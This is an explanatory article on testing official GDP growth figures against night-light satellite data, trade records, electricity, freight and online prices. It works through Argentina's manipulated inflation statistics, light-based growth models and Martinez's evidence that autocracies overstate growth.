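# Checking official growth figures with night lights, trade records, electricity and freight

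## Why do governments misreport growth, and what makes a check independent?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Its growth rate, adjusted for inflation, is the figure that voters, lenders and foreign governments most often use to judge how a country is doing. In most countries a government agency compiles this figure, and some governments have altered it. Outsiders can rarely audit the agency, so economists compare its figures with records that the government does not produce or would find hard to fake: night lights recorded by satellites, trading partners' customs data, electricity use, freight, and prices on shop websites. The same records are relevant to a newer question, whether a state or a company could hide a jump in output caused by artificial intelligence.

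### How an office arrives at a growth rate

Statistical offices can't observe GDP directly, so they estimate it by adding up all spending, all incomes, or the value each industry adds to the materials it buys. In principle, the three totals agree. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Luis Martinez (2017) lists the usual data sources: surveys of particular industries, censuses of factories and farms, household surveys, and reports from banks, utilities, transport companies and the various levels of government. Tax records fill gaps, and public accounts show what ministries and local authorities spend. The office publishes a first estimate each quarter and revises it as more complete data arrive.

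Any of the inputs to official growth figures can be wrong or falsified, but some are more vulnerable than others. Outsiders can compare reported exports with the buying country's import records, and a household survey with other surveys. They have a much harder time checking what a ministry says it spent on roads.

The sum of all this is nominal GDP, in current money. If prices rise 8% and the country produces exactly what it produced last year, nominal GDP still rises 8%. The office therefore divides by a price index, the deflator, to obtain real GDP:

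1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + inflation)

Suppose nominal GDP rises 12% and prices rise 8%. Real growth is 1.12 ÷ 1.08 − 1, or 3.7%. If the statistics office reports inflation of 6% instead, the same nominal figure gives real growth of 5.7%. Understating inflation by two points adds almost two points to reported growth, without anyone changing a production figure. If the office did this every year for ten years, the economy would appear to have grown by 73% when it had grown by 44%.

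The deflator covers everything the country produces, from haircuts to machine tools, while the better-known consumer price index (CPI) covers what households buy, including imports. Statistical offices use consumer prices to build the deflator, so a false CPI can easily distort real GDP. The size of the distortion depends on what officials choose to do with the deflator.

### Reasons to report too much, and too little

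The obvious motive for exaggerating growth is to stay in power. Voters punish governments for slumps. Autocrats have less to fear from voters, but Martinez points to research in which bad official figures help discontented citizens to act at the same time, and in which a ruler who presides over low growth loses the support of a group he depends on, such as the army. The published version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022), found signs of greater exaggeration where the incentive was stronger.

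Lower-level officials have a career incentive to overstate growth when their superiors reward it, so the numbers may be wrong before they reach the capital. Provincial reporting in China is the usual example. Officials may also misreport out of fear. *Illuminating GDP*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, notes that the Soviet government executed the officials responsible for the 1937 census, and that Greece prosecuted and convicted the statistician it had engaged in 2010 to clean up its data.

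Borrowing gives a finance ministry a reason to report a higher GDP, because lenders look at debt as a share of GDP and a larger GDP makes the same debt look lighter. But it can also give a government a reason to report a lower one. After its default, Argentina issued securities in 2005 and 2010 that paid out only if the level and growth of GDP met set conditions, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court explained in *Commercial Court decides EUR 1.33 billion Argentina sovereign debt claim* (2023). In 2014 the government rebased its GDP, changing the year whose prices it used to value output, and then argued that it owed nothing for 2013. Investors sued in London and won €1.33 billion in the High Court's *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*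 (2024). The case was decided on the wording of the contract, so it does not prove that anyone rebased GDP to avoid paying, but it does show how much money can depend on a lower GDP figure.

Aid also affects the incentive to misreport in poor countries. The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, uses a ceiling on national income per person to decide which countries can receive its grants and cheap loans. Among countries that began below the ceiling, Martinez found signs of exaggeration only after they had crossed it and lost their eligibility. This is consistent with governments seeing no reason to exaggerate growth while a low reported income helps them qualify for aid.

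Governments may also underreport growth to keep some activity secret. A state that is expanding an arms industry or trading in breach of sanctions may understate the size of its economy to avoid questions. This motive is plausible but hard to document, because successful concealment goes undetected.

### Proxies, elasticities and errors

A proxy is a measured quantity that moves with economic activity and can stand in for it. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012), which made night lights a standard proxy, gives an earlier example. A historian studying how regions of the Habsburg Empire fared between 1870 and 1910 had no regional GDP figures, so he or she used the number of letters people mailed.

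Estimating a growth rate from a proxy requires an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Henderson and colleagues put the elasticity of measured GDP with respect to light at roughly 0.3, so a country whose lights grow by 10% would, on average, report about 3% more GDP. The direction matters because the elasticity of light with respect to GDP is a different number.

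Measurement error is the gap between a recorded figure and the true one, whatever the cause. It is often very large even without fraud. According to *How much should we trust developing country GDP?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a 2013 revision raised Nigeria's recorded GDP by 89%, and a similar revision in 2010 raised Ghana's by 60%. The Penn World Table, a standard collection of national income data, grades countries from A to D, and Henderson and colleagues cite margins of error of 10% for an A and 30% for a D. All 43 countries of sub-Saharan Africa had a C or a D.

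Two poor measures of growth can be better than one. If two estimates are each typically two points off and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically only 1.4 points off. Averaging gains nothing if both rely on the same faulty survey. If someone deliberately falsified the first measure, the second must also be one that they could not alter or did not think to alter.

### Who produces the record

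How well a check meets that condition depends mostly on who makes the record and how difficult or damaging it would be for a government to falsify it.

American satellites collect night-light images, American scientists process them, and anyone can download the results. A government that wanted to fake this record would have to install real lamps and pay for the power. At an elasticity of 0.3, faking two percentage points of annual growth would require nearly 7% more light every year, almost doubling a country's light in a decade. Money and Banking concedes that a regime could do this in theory, but cites North Korea's darkness as a sign that it is not common. The record is very hard to forge, but it is fairly easy to misread because light is not closely linked to GDP.

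Trade records offer an independent check because one country's exports are another's imports, and each country's customs service records the trade for its own purposes, including collecting duty. To support a false export figure, a government would need its partners to report false import figures or traders to file false papers abroad, so it would have to persuade people in several countries whom it doesn't control. However, customs records don't cover the large part of an economy that isn't traded across borders.

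Electricity and freight figures usually come from domestic bodies, often state-owned ones. To forge them, a government might only have to instruct a utility or a railway and keep the false numbers consistent with fuel deliveries and customers' bills. The figures are useful because fewer people look at them. A minister who pressures the statistical office over GDP may not bother with rail tonnage. This protection weakens once economists publish growth estimates based on freight, because officials then have a reason to care about the freight figures too.

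Prices on a shop's website fall between these cases. A government can pressure a domestic shop, but anyone abroad can copy its prices, and the shop would have to sell at any false prices it posted.

### Argentina, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to hold it down. According to the slides *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government tried to find out which shops the statistical office, INDEC, sampled. In January 2007 it took direct control of INDEC and dismissed the people who compiled the CPI. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% through 2007, while expected inflation in surveys of the public reached 30% by the end of the year.

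Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist then studying in the United States, began collecting prices himself. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) describes his method. From October 2007 to March 2011, a program read the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day and stored the price of every product. Cavallo averaged the daily price changes within each category (milk alone had 781 varieties) and combined the categories using the official CPI weights. He then compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods, and did much the same in four other countries.

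In those four countries, the two sources gave similar inflation rates. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures. In Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. But in Argentina, the online rate was 20.14%, while the official rate was 8.38%.

The Argentine gap is more convincing because online and official figures agreed elsewhere, but the one supermarket could still have been unusual. Cavallo found that the gap remained when he used a second, smaller shop that sold only online to richer customers. It also remained when he used only the 597 products that had at some time been under price controls, in case INDEC was sampling those, because shops had raised these prices quickly whenever a control lapsed. He also rebuilt INDEC's basket of basic foods, whose composition was public. Its cost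 rose 91% using online prices and 31% in the official figures. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online cost of the basket jumped, while the official cost hardly changed.

Official inflation rose and fell in step with the online rate but was only about a third as high. Cavallo guessed that officials had scaled down the total at the end of the process, which would have taken only a handful of people, rather than falsifying thousands of individual prices. Economists suggested that the government wanted to pay less interest on inflation-linked bonds and transfer less money to the provinces. Cavallo thought it more likely that the government had meant to hide a temporary rise in prices and then could not find a way to stop.

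The effect on growth was smaller than the formula above implies. The CPI and the GDP deflator had moved together until 2006, but from 2007 the government let the deflator rise considerably faster than the CPI. Cavallo calculated that if the government had used the false CPI instead, it would have had to announce real growth of over 10% for several years, which no one would have believed. The press seldom looked at the deflator, so the government risked little by making it more accurate. The deflator still rose much less than online prices. When adjusted with the online price index instead, output shrank by 4% in the year to June 2009 and grew by only 0.5% in the year to March 2011, when the official rate was about 10%.

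In February 2011 Argentina's government sent letters to several economists who published rival figures, imposing large fines and threatening prison. Most of those threatened gave in, and seven provinces said they would stop publishing their own price indices. The online index survived because, as Cavallo and Rigobon (2016) note in *The Billion Prices Project*, its makers could gather Argentine prices from outside the country. The site that carried it, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), published an Argentine index until February 2018.

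Official consequences came slowly. The International Monetary Fund, whose members must supply accurate data, found in July 2011 that Argentina's CPI and GDP data both breached this requirement, and censured the country in February 2013, according to the IMF (2016). Argentina was the first country to be censured in this way, according to MercoPress (2016). The manipulation ended only when a new government took office in December 2015. That government declared a statistical emergency the next month and published revised GDP for 2004 to 2015 on 29 June 2016, according to the Republic of Argentina's *Form 18-K/A* (2016), a filing with the US securities regulator. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016.

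The revision makes it possible to test the check. A chart from IADE, an Argentine institute for economic research, gives yearly growth before and after it, both in 2004 prices:

| Year | Growth before the 2016 revision (%) | Growth after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2009 | 0.1 | −6.0 |
| 2010 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| 2011 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 2012 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2013 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 2014 | 0.5 | −2.6 |

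The revision lowered average growth for 2004 to 2015 from 4.7% a year to 3.7%. Cavallo's rough calculation had picked up the most important fact, a deep recession in 2009 that the original official series barely showed, but it greatly underestimated the recovery. It put growth at 5% in the year to June 2010 and almost zero by March 2011, whereas the revised series has 10.4% for 2010 and 6.1% for 2011. The periods do not match exactly, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Cavallo had offered the calculation only as a lower bound, and a supermarket's prices are a poor deflator for an economy that also produces soybeans, buildings and government services. The online index was strong evidence that the inflation figures were false, but a much less reliable guide to actual growth.

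The affair is still in the courts. Guillermo Moreno, the former domestic trade secretary, received a three-year sentence for interfering with the statistics. In July 2026 appeal judges ruled that the case had lapsed because too much time had passed (Cappiello, 2026, *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*). In September they rejected a prosecutor's appeal and told a trial court to review whether to annul the conviction (Cappiello, 2026, *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*).

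## How is light seen from space turned into a growth estimate?

Night lights are hard to fake, but satellites measure brightness, not income. Scientists first reduce thousands of images to one brightness figure for each country and year. Economists then estimate how much growth a change in brightness implies, and how much to trust that estimate relative to the official figure.

### From nightly images to a yearly figure

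The longer record comes from the US Air Force weather satellites of the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). Engineers designed the sensors to show clouds by moonlight, but the sensors also happened to pick up the lights of towns. Each satellite passes over every place once a night, between 8:30 and 10 p.m. local time, according to Henderson and colleagues. Scientists at NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, discard nights in the bright half of the lunar month, summer nights when the sun sets late, and images spoiled by cloud, forest fires or the northern and southern lights. On average, 39 usable nights a year remain for each spot. The scientists average the images from these nights and publish a grid of squares a little under a kilometre across, each with a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63 (brightest). The yearly series runs from 1992 to 2013.

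A country's light figure is the average over all its squares, weighted by land area. Light growth of x% means this average rose by x%.

The scale loses information at both ends. Its highest value is 63, so a square that has reached it shows no further growth. This saturation affects 1.6% of squares in the Netherlands and almost none in poor countries. At the bottom, the filters that remove noise also remove faint lamps, so more than 99% of Madagascar and Mozambique registers as dark. The sensors also age, and the Air Force adjusts their amplification without recording the setting, so a rise from 30 to 33 may come from the instrument. Economists therefore compare countries within the same years, because a sensor change that brightens every country by a similar percentage does not affect the comparison.

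Researchers also compare growth rates instead of levels, because changes over time are more informative. Most of Canada is empty, so its average brightness is lower than Bangladesh's, although its average income is more than thirty times higher. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP rose by 119% and its brightness by 72%, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7%. In Indonesia's financial crisis of 1998, GDP fell by 13% and brightness by 6%. Satellites can also detect a single town. In late 1998, people found sapphires near Ilakaka, a truck stop in southern Madagascar, and lights then appeared where the archive had shown none in the previous seven years.

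The newer record comes from an instrument called the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS). It starts in April 2012, shows finer detail and dimmer lights, and comes in monthly totals. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) point out in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* that VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 a.m., well after most people have finished their evening shopping and meals.

Monthly figures come from very few nights. Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022), in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, counted five usable observations a month for the median developing country. Regions near the poles have none in midsummer. The processing subtracts a background glow, which can give dark countryside negative light values, so Beyer and colleagues counted only squares above zero. On 12 January 2017, a recalibration of the sensors raised recorded light worldwide. Even after such corrections,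 some countries' lights appear to have more than tripled in a year, and Beyer and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 5% of growth rates.

Because the two instruments differ, researchers who want a long history have to adjust one series to fit the other. *Shedding light on development*, a 2025 paper, tests a combined series covering 1992 to 2021.

### Combining lights with official growth

Henderson and colleagues work with three growth rates for each country. True growth, y, is unknown. Reported growth, z, and the growth of lights, x, are known, and the model links them to y:

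z = y + e_z

x = βy + e_x

The term e_z is the measurement error in official growth, and β is the elasticity of lights with respect to true GDP. Everything else that changes the recorded light goes into e_x, including sensor faults and the mix of industries, since a steelworks adds more light than a software company with the same output. The model assumes that e_z and e_x are unrelated, and that neither depends on true growth. Each growth rate is a deviation from the average across countries, which keeps the algebra short.

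The first step is to regress reported growth on light growth, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts z from x. Its slope, ψ, is the covariance of x and z (how far they move together) divided by the variance of x (how widely it spreads around its average). Under the model's assumptions this equals

ψ = β var(y) ÷ [β² var(y) + var(e_x)]

Because this formula does not include the error in official growth, that error scatters the points around the line without changing its slope. Economists can therefore calibrate lights against GDP figures they know to be bad. Henderson and colleagues found no significant difference in slope between countries with good and bad statistics.

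Each country now has two estimates of growth, the official z and the prediction ψx. The model takes a weighted average:

estimate = λz + (1 − λ)ψx

The official figure misses true growth by e_z. The prediction misses it by an amount whose variance, after some algebra, is

V = var(y) var(e_x) ÷ [β² var(y) + var(e_x)]

Since the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the combined error is λ² var(e_z) + (1 − λ)² V. Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the weight that makes it as small as possible:

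λ = V ÷ [V + var(e_z)]

An official figure with no error would get a weight of 1. The weight is lower when the official figure has more error, and higher when night lights are a less reliable measure of growth.

### Three observations, four unknowns

To calculate λ, one needs four numbers: β and the variances of y, e_z and e_x. The data supply only three equations:

var(z) = var(y) + var(e_z)

var(x) = β² var(y) + var(e_x)

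cov(x, z) = β var(y)

The same data can therefore fit different combinations of measurement error and β. Among developing countries with better statistics, official growth had a variance of about 0.060, and its covariance with light growth was about 0.062. If those countries' figures were perfect, var(y) would be 0.060 and β would be 0.062 ÷ 0.060, or 1.03. If a fifth of the variance were error, var(y) would be 0.048 and β would be 1.29. More observations of the same two series would not show which value is right.

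Henderson and colleagues estimated growth from light by making an assumption about the quality of official data. They measured growth from 1992/93 to 2005/06 in 113 low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank had scored these countries' statistical systems from 0 to 10, and 30 of them scored 3 or less. The model allows official growth figures to have larger errors in those 30 countries than in the other 83, but assumes the same relationship between lights and true growth in both groups. For the 83, they assumed that true growth accounted for 90% of the variance in official growth.

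The other numbers follow from this. The variance of true growth is 90% of 0.060, or 0.054, which leaves 0.006 for error among the 83 better-measured countries. Official growth varied more among the 30 worse-measured countries, with a variance of about 0.091, so their error variance is 0.037. β is 0.062 ÷ 0.054, or 1.15, and V is 0.035. The weight on official growth is then 0.85 for the 83 and 0.48 for the 30, so lights and official figures count about equally for the 30.

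The data do not determine the 90% figure. When Henderson and colleagues varied it from 100% down to 60%, the weight on official growth fell from 0.56 to 0.26 in the 30 countries and from 1 to 0.45 in the other 83. Official growth strayed much less from the line fitted to lights in the countries with the best World Bank scores, which is separate evidence that the scores are informative. This supports treating the two groups differently, but it does not show how large the error is in either.

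### Why one elasticity is 0.3 and the other is above one

The model yields two elasticities. The slope ψ, the elasticity of measured GDP with respect to lights, is about 0.3. The estimate was 0.28 in yearly data for 188 countries and 0.33 in the thirteen-year comparison of 113 countries. The elasticity of lights with respect to true GDP, β, is 1.15.

These figures are compatible because light growth is a noisy measure of true growth. Only about 36% of the variance in light growth comes from differences in true growth, and the rest comes from sensors, industry mix and other causes. If 1% more GDP goes with 1.15% more light, then without noise, 1% more light would go with 1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.87%, more GDP. But most of an unusually fast rise in light is likely to be noise, so the predicted rise in GDP should be smaller. Multiplying 0.87 by 0.36 gives a predicted rise of 0.31% in GDP for each 1% rise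 in light.

So β describes how economies produce light, and ψ is the number to use for estimating growth from it. ψ can also be used where no official growth figure exists. In sub-Saharan Africa, inland lights grew by 0.131 more in logarithms (roughly 13%) than coastal ones between 1992/93 and 2007/08. Henderson and colleagues multiplied this difference by 0.327 and concluded that inland GDP had grown about 4% more over the fifteen years, or a third of a percentage point a year.

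### Myanmar and the other 29 countries

Myanmar reported growth of 10.02% a year from 1992/93 to 2005/06, the highest rate among the 30 countries with poor statistics. At that rate, its economy would have grown to nearly three and a half times its original size.

The line that Henderson and colleagues fitted to the thirteen-year changes, with growth in natural logarithms, is

predicted GDP growth = 0.365 + 0.327 × light growth

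The published results imply that Myanmar's lights became only about 17% brighter over the period, a logarithmic change of 0.16. The line then predicts 0.365 + 0.327 × 0.16 = 0.417. Spread over thirteen years, this is 0.0321 a year, or 3.26%. The official rate of 10.02% is 0.0955 in logarithms. The combined estimate is

0.484 × 0.0955 + 0.516 × 0.0321 = 0.0628

or 6.48% a year. On that figure the economy a little more than doubled.

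The same calculation gave these results for ten of the 30 countries:

| Country | Official growth (% a year) | Predicted from lights (% a year) | Combined (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.02 | 3.26 | 6.48 |
| Vietnam | 7.60 | 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Angola | 6.99 | 3.88 | 5.37 |
| Liberia | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.89 |
| Ghana | 4.60 | 3.71 | 4.14 |
| Nigeria | 4.04 | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1.82 | 4.91 | 3.40 |
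| Haiti | −0.28 | 2.73 | 1.27 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | −0.52 | 3.05 | 1.30 |
| Burundi | −0.71 | 2.89 | 1.13 |

Henderson and colleagues report revisions to growth of up to three percentage points a year, but only Myanmar's was that large. No other country's growth changed by as much as two points, and in 16 of the 30 countries it changed by less than half a point.

The method lowers most of the high growth rates and raises most of the low ones. It would tend to do so even if no government had lied, because lights are a noisy measure and the predictions therefore stay fairly close to the average. The constant of 0.365 means that a country whose lights had not changed would still get a prediction of about 2.8% a year. Myanmar's lights would have had to become almost fifteen times brighter for the prediction to match its official figure. The revision is a reason to distrust the 10%,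 and Henderson and colleagues add that the regime had no objection to exaggerating, but the gap does not show how much the regime exaggerated, if at all. Burundi's upward revision has a more innocent explanation. The country was in civil war or recovering from it for much of the period, and its statisticians could easily have missed economic activity.

The constant is estimated from official growth rates, so lights can show that one country's reported growth is out of line with the others', but not that every country's is inflated. If all 113 governments had overstated growth by one percentage point a year, every prediction from lights would also be one point too high.

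### Objections to the weights

Chen and Nordhaus, in *Using luminosity data as a proxy for economic statistics* (2011), applied a variant of the same method to countries and smaller areas, and gave lights less weight. They judged that the errors in official data from countries with good statistical grades were small compared with those in the light data. Nordhaus told the US National Science Foundation that lights might add something for countries with the two lowest grades, D and E, because their standard accounts are so poor.

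Both teams find lights most useful where official statistics are worst, so they disagree less than it may seem. Under the 90% assumption, Henderson and colleagues gave lights a weight of only 0.15 in the better-measured developing countries. If they had assumed that those countries' figures were perfect, the weight would have been zero there and 0.44 in the other 30.

In a working paper, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space: A Comment*, Berliant and Weiss (2013) raise a more basic problem, which is that the model omits the price of electricity. People use more light when they get richer, but also when power gets cheaper. If a government cuts electricity prices, the country's lights may grow faster than its income, and the growth estimate will then be too high. They therefore added household electricity prices to the regression.

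Only 27 countries had the price data needed for the long comparison. In this group the coefficient on lights was 0.16, about half the original 0.33, even before prices were added to the regression. Adding them raised the coefficient slightly, to 0.17, and raised the share of variation in growth that the regression explained from 6% to 18%. Prices do seem to matter, but most of the change in the coefficient came from switching to a much smaller set of countries. That set also included rich countries, where Henderson and colleagues had already found hints of a lower coefficient. Twenty-seven countries are too few to replace the original estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the coefficient is about 0.3 for every group of countries.

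Berliant and Weiss also argue that the combined estimate is biased. In their version of the model, which has no constant, noise reduces the prediction ψx to about 36% of growth, so the weighted average for a poorly measured country would be about a third too low on average. But the regression behind the published estimates has a constant, which raises the average prediction to match average official growth. The estimates are still pulled toward the average, as in Myanmar and Burundi. Berliant and Weiss's third complaint, that the theory does not allow for the country and year adjustments in the yearly regressions, is fair, but the published country estimates do not use those regressions.

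### A third signal

Civelli, Gaduh and Yousuf, in *Measuring Economic Growth With A Fully Identified Three-Signal Model*, remove the need to assume how good the official data are. They add a third measure, the growth of land covered by towns and cities, u, which they take from European Space Agency maps:

u = β_u y + e_u

This brings two new unknowns, β_u and the variance of e_u, but three new equations, for the variance of u and its covariances with z and x. There are now six equations for six unknowns. The solution for the variance of true growth is simple:

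var(y) = cov(x, z) × cov(u, z) ÷ cov(x, u)

The method assumes that lights, urban land and official GDP have only true growth in common, so if two of them move together closely, true growth must be driving both. Dividing the variance of true growth by var(z), the variance of official growth, gives the share of official variance that is genuine, which Henderson and colleagues had to assume. This share depends only on three correlations. Across 178 countries between 1995 and 2019, official growth had a correlation of 0.63 with light growth and 0.42 with urban growth, and light and urban growth had a correlation of 0.34. The share is therefore 0.63 × 0.42 ÷ 0.34, or 0.78, and the resulting weight on official growth is 0.60.

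Civelli and colleagues then separated countries by the World Bank's rating of their statistics. In countries with strong statistics, the genuine share was 94% and official growth got a weight of 0.88. In countries with weak statistics, the figures were 38% and 0.20. The results for strong statistics are close to what Henderson and colleagues had assumed and calculated, but the weight of 0.20 is well below the 0.48 that their 2012 model gave official growth in countries with poor statistics. The two studies cover different years and draw the line between good and bad statistics differently, so their weights need not agree. Civelli and colleagues calculated that using the overall weight of 0.60 for the weak group would typically shift a country's estimated growth over the whole period by 14 percentage points, when average growth was 82%.

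However, this method replaces one assumption with another, that the errors in lights and in urban land are unrelated. Civelli and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the two datasets come from different satellites and technologies, which addresses instrument faults. But the errors also include anything that changes lights or land without a matching change in GDP. If a government builds a new district and few people move in, the streetlights and the built-up area both grow by more than output. The correlation of 0.34 would then partly reflect shared error, and the method would understate the accuracy of official figures. If shared error accounted for 0.04 of the 0.34, the genuine share of official variance would be 0.88 instead of 0.78.

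### Quarterly estimates

Beyer and colleagues found another way around the missing equation, using cloud. They estimated the elasticity for VIIRS data by quarter, where a cloudy season leaves fewer nights to average. If each night's reading has an error with variance s², and the errors are independent, the average of N nights has an error variance of s² ÷ N. In the notation used above, the second and third equations of the original model then combine into

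var(x) = β cov(x, z) + s² ÷ N

Satellite operators record N, so a regression can estimate both β and s² with no assumption about the quality of official data. Beyer and colleagues calculated the variances and covariances over two-year periods for 84 emerging and developing countries between 2013 and 2020. They obtained a β of 1.55, with estimates from 1.36 to 1.81 for different groups of countries. The standard error was 0.54, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.6, a range that includes the 1.15 from the older satellites. Averaging over more clear nights reduces only some kinds of error. A shift from steel to software affects every night of the quarter alike, so averaging doesn't remove the error it causes.

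With β at 1.55, one-third of the variance in official quarterly growth is genuine and two-thirds is error. The best combined estimate gives the light-based prediction a weight of 0.67 and the official figure 0.33. However, the satellite data has very little effect on that prediction. Beyer and colleagues found that light growth ten points faster than usual raises predicted GDP growth by 0.16 points. Among middle-income countries, the middle half of light growth readings ran from −4% to 17%. Moving across that whole range changes the prediction by a third of a point and the combined estimate by less than a quarter of a point. The rest of the prediction comes from the country's own average growth and the average of all countries in that quarter, so the large weight mostly pulls the official figure toward those averages.

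Without lights, the error variance of a prediction would equal the variance of true growth, which is 2.62 in this sample. Because 98% of the variance in quarterly light growth is noise, lights reduce the error variance by only 2%, to 2.56. In the thirteen-year comparison by Henderson and colleagues, lights reduced it by 36%, from 0.054 to 0.035. It would therefore be almost impossible to catch a government that exaggerated growth for a single quarter this way, but a decade of exaggeration would leave a gap like the one seen in Myanmar.

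## Do autocracies overstate their growth?

Myanmar's night lights made its reported growth of 10% a year look suspicious, but they could not show that the regime had lied, because any single country may have an unusual economy. A pattern across many countries would be stronger evidence. If governments exaggerate when no free press or independent court can stop them, less free countries should report more GDP growth for the same growth in light. Martinez calls this pattern the autocracy gradient. He looked for it in data from 184 countries for 1992 to 2013 and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

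### How the test works

Martinez used GDP figures from the World Bank, yearly brightness from the DMSP satellites, and scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world. Its scale runs from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). His regression has roughly this form:

log GDP = b × log light + c × score + d × (score × log light) + country effect + year effect + error

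The country effect is a separate constant for each country that absorbs whatever stays the same over the period, such as the country's size or latitude. The year effect absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a switch to a more sensitive satellite sensor. The remaining variation shows how a country's reported GDP moves when its own lights get brighter or dimmer.

In this equation, the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to light is b + d × score. If d is zero, a 1% rise in light goes with the same percentage rise in reported GDP in Norway as in North Korea. If d is positive, it goes with a larger rise in less free countries, a pattern called the autocracy gradient.

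The term c × score allows for the possibility that a new dictator neglects street lighting, which would make the country look dark for its income even if its statistics were accurate. With that shift accounted for, the regression tests whether reported GDP also responds more strongly to changes in light in autocracies.

To see why a stronger response could reveal exaggeration, suppose that a government inflates its growth by a fixed proportion θ:

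reported growth = (1 + θ) × true growth

Suppose also that 1% more light goes with ψ% more true GDP in every country. For each 1% of extra light, an honest government then reports ψ% more GDP, and the exaggerating government reports (1 + θ)ψ% more. Dividing the second elasticity by the first gives 1 + θ, because ψ cancels out. Martinez can therefore estimate θ without knowing ψ, assuming only that, without manipulation, the relationship between light and reported GDP would not depend on how democratic a country is.

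The published estimate of d is 0.022, so each point on the Freedom House scale adds 0.022 to the elasticity. A country with a score of 6 would have an elasticity 0.088 higher than one with a score of 2. If the freer country's elasticity were 0.25, for example, the other's would be 0.338, or 35% higher. If light grew by 8% in both, the freer country would report GDP growth of 2% and the other 2.7%. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, uses the same two growth rates to explain Martinez's result. At these rates, an economy that had grown by 52% over the 21 years from 1992 to 2013 would appear to have grown by 75%.

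An online replication, *Martinez (2022)*, translated the study's code into another programming language and obtained 0.0216 for d. This checks the calculation but does not test whether exaggeration is the right explanation for the result.

The estimate has changed since the study first appeared. In an April 2018 draft, Martinez used data up to 2008 from 179 countries and found that the most autocratic regimes inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, so they would have reported true growth of 2% as 2.3% to 2.6%. The published factor of 1.35 is above this range, so the 35% is better treated as a rough estimate than as a precise measurement.

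The 35% estimate also depends on exaggeration being proportional to growth. A government that added one point to its growth rate every year would not steepen the relationship in the same way. Taken literally, a fixed factor would mean that autocracies also exaggerate their recessions, reporting a 2% fall as 2.7%, which they have no obvious reason to do. The 35% makes more sense as an average over a period in which most economies were growing.

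### Other reasons for a higher elasticity

The assumption that light and true growth are related in the same way everywhere could easily be wrong. Autocracies differ from democracies in many ways besides how honestly they report growth, and some of these differences could raise the elasticity.

The most obvious alternative explanation is economic structure. A mine or an oil terminal can add a great deal to GDP and very little to a country's lights. If autocracies grew mainly through such industries, they would truthfully report more growth per unit of light. Martinez found that neither changes in the mix of industries nor changes in the split of GDP between consumption, investment and other spending explained the difference between autocracies and democracies.

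Electrification could have a similar effect. The same growth brings many new lights in a country that is still connecting villages to the grid, but fewer where every town already has power, so each extra unit of light there goes with more GDP. The gradient remained when Martinez controlled for access to electricity, urbanisation and how concentrated activity was in a few places.

Weak statistical offices could also produce the gradient, without any deliberate manipulation, if they are more common in autocracies and tend to overstate growth. An office that surveys only large modern firms, for example, might miss the farms and street traders that grow more slowly. Random errors in GDP would not create a gradient, because they leave the elasticity unchanged. Martinez found that differences in initial income, in the World Bank's ratings of statistical capacity and in membership of the United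 Nations' list of least developed countries did not explain the result.

Martinez also allowed for changes of satellite, geographic location and squares that had reached the sensor's maximum brightness. These are faults of the old DMSP instruments, which supplied all the light data for his main estimate. In the December 2021 version, the last before publication, he wrote that the gradient held when he changed the data sources, specification and sample.

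Such tests can rule out only the differences that someone has measured. Another difference that affects light-based estimates is how much growth varies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found, using reported GDP for 176 countries, that growth is considerably more variable in autocracies than in democracies. Noise in the light data lowers the estimated elasticity, but less where true growth varies more, because a larger share of the change in light then reflects real changes in the economy. Autocracies could therefore have a higher estimated elasticity even if every government told the truth.

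The effect could be large. Henderson and colleagues' figures for thirteen-year growth in developing countries give an elasticity of 0.31. If the variance of true growth were 50% higher and nothing else changed, the same formula would give 0.40, which is 27% higher. The true difference in variance is unknown, and the reported difference may be misleading, since a government that inflates growth by a fixed proportion also makes its growth look more variable. The main regression alone therefore cannot rule out this explanation. But more variable true growth should raise the elasticity of every part of GDP, including the parts that are hard to fake, and Martinez's results for the separate parts don't appear to follow that pattern.

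### Where and when the gradient appears

Martinez ran the test separately on the components of GDP. He found a gradient in investment and government spending, where outsiders have the least to check the official figures against, but none in private consumption, exports or imports.

This is the study's best evidence that the gradient comes from manipulation, because it isn't obvious why noisy satellite data or patchy electricity would affect the figures for public works but not those for trade. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Some autocracies respond to growth by building roads, dams and ministries faster than democracies would, and accurate accounts would then show a steeper rise in the same two components.

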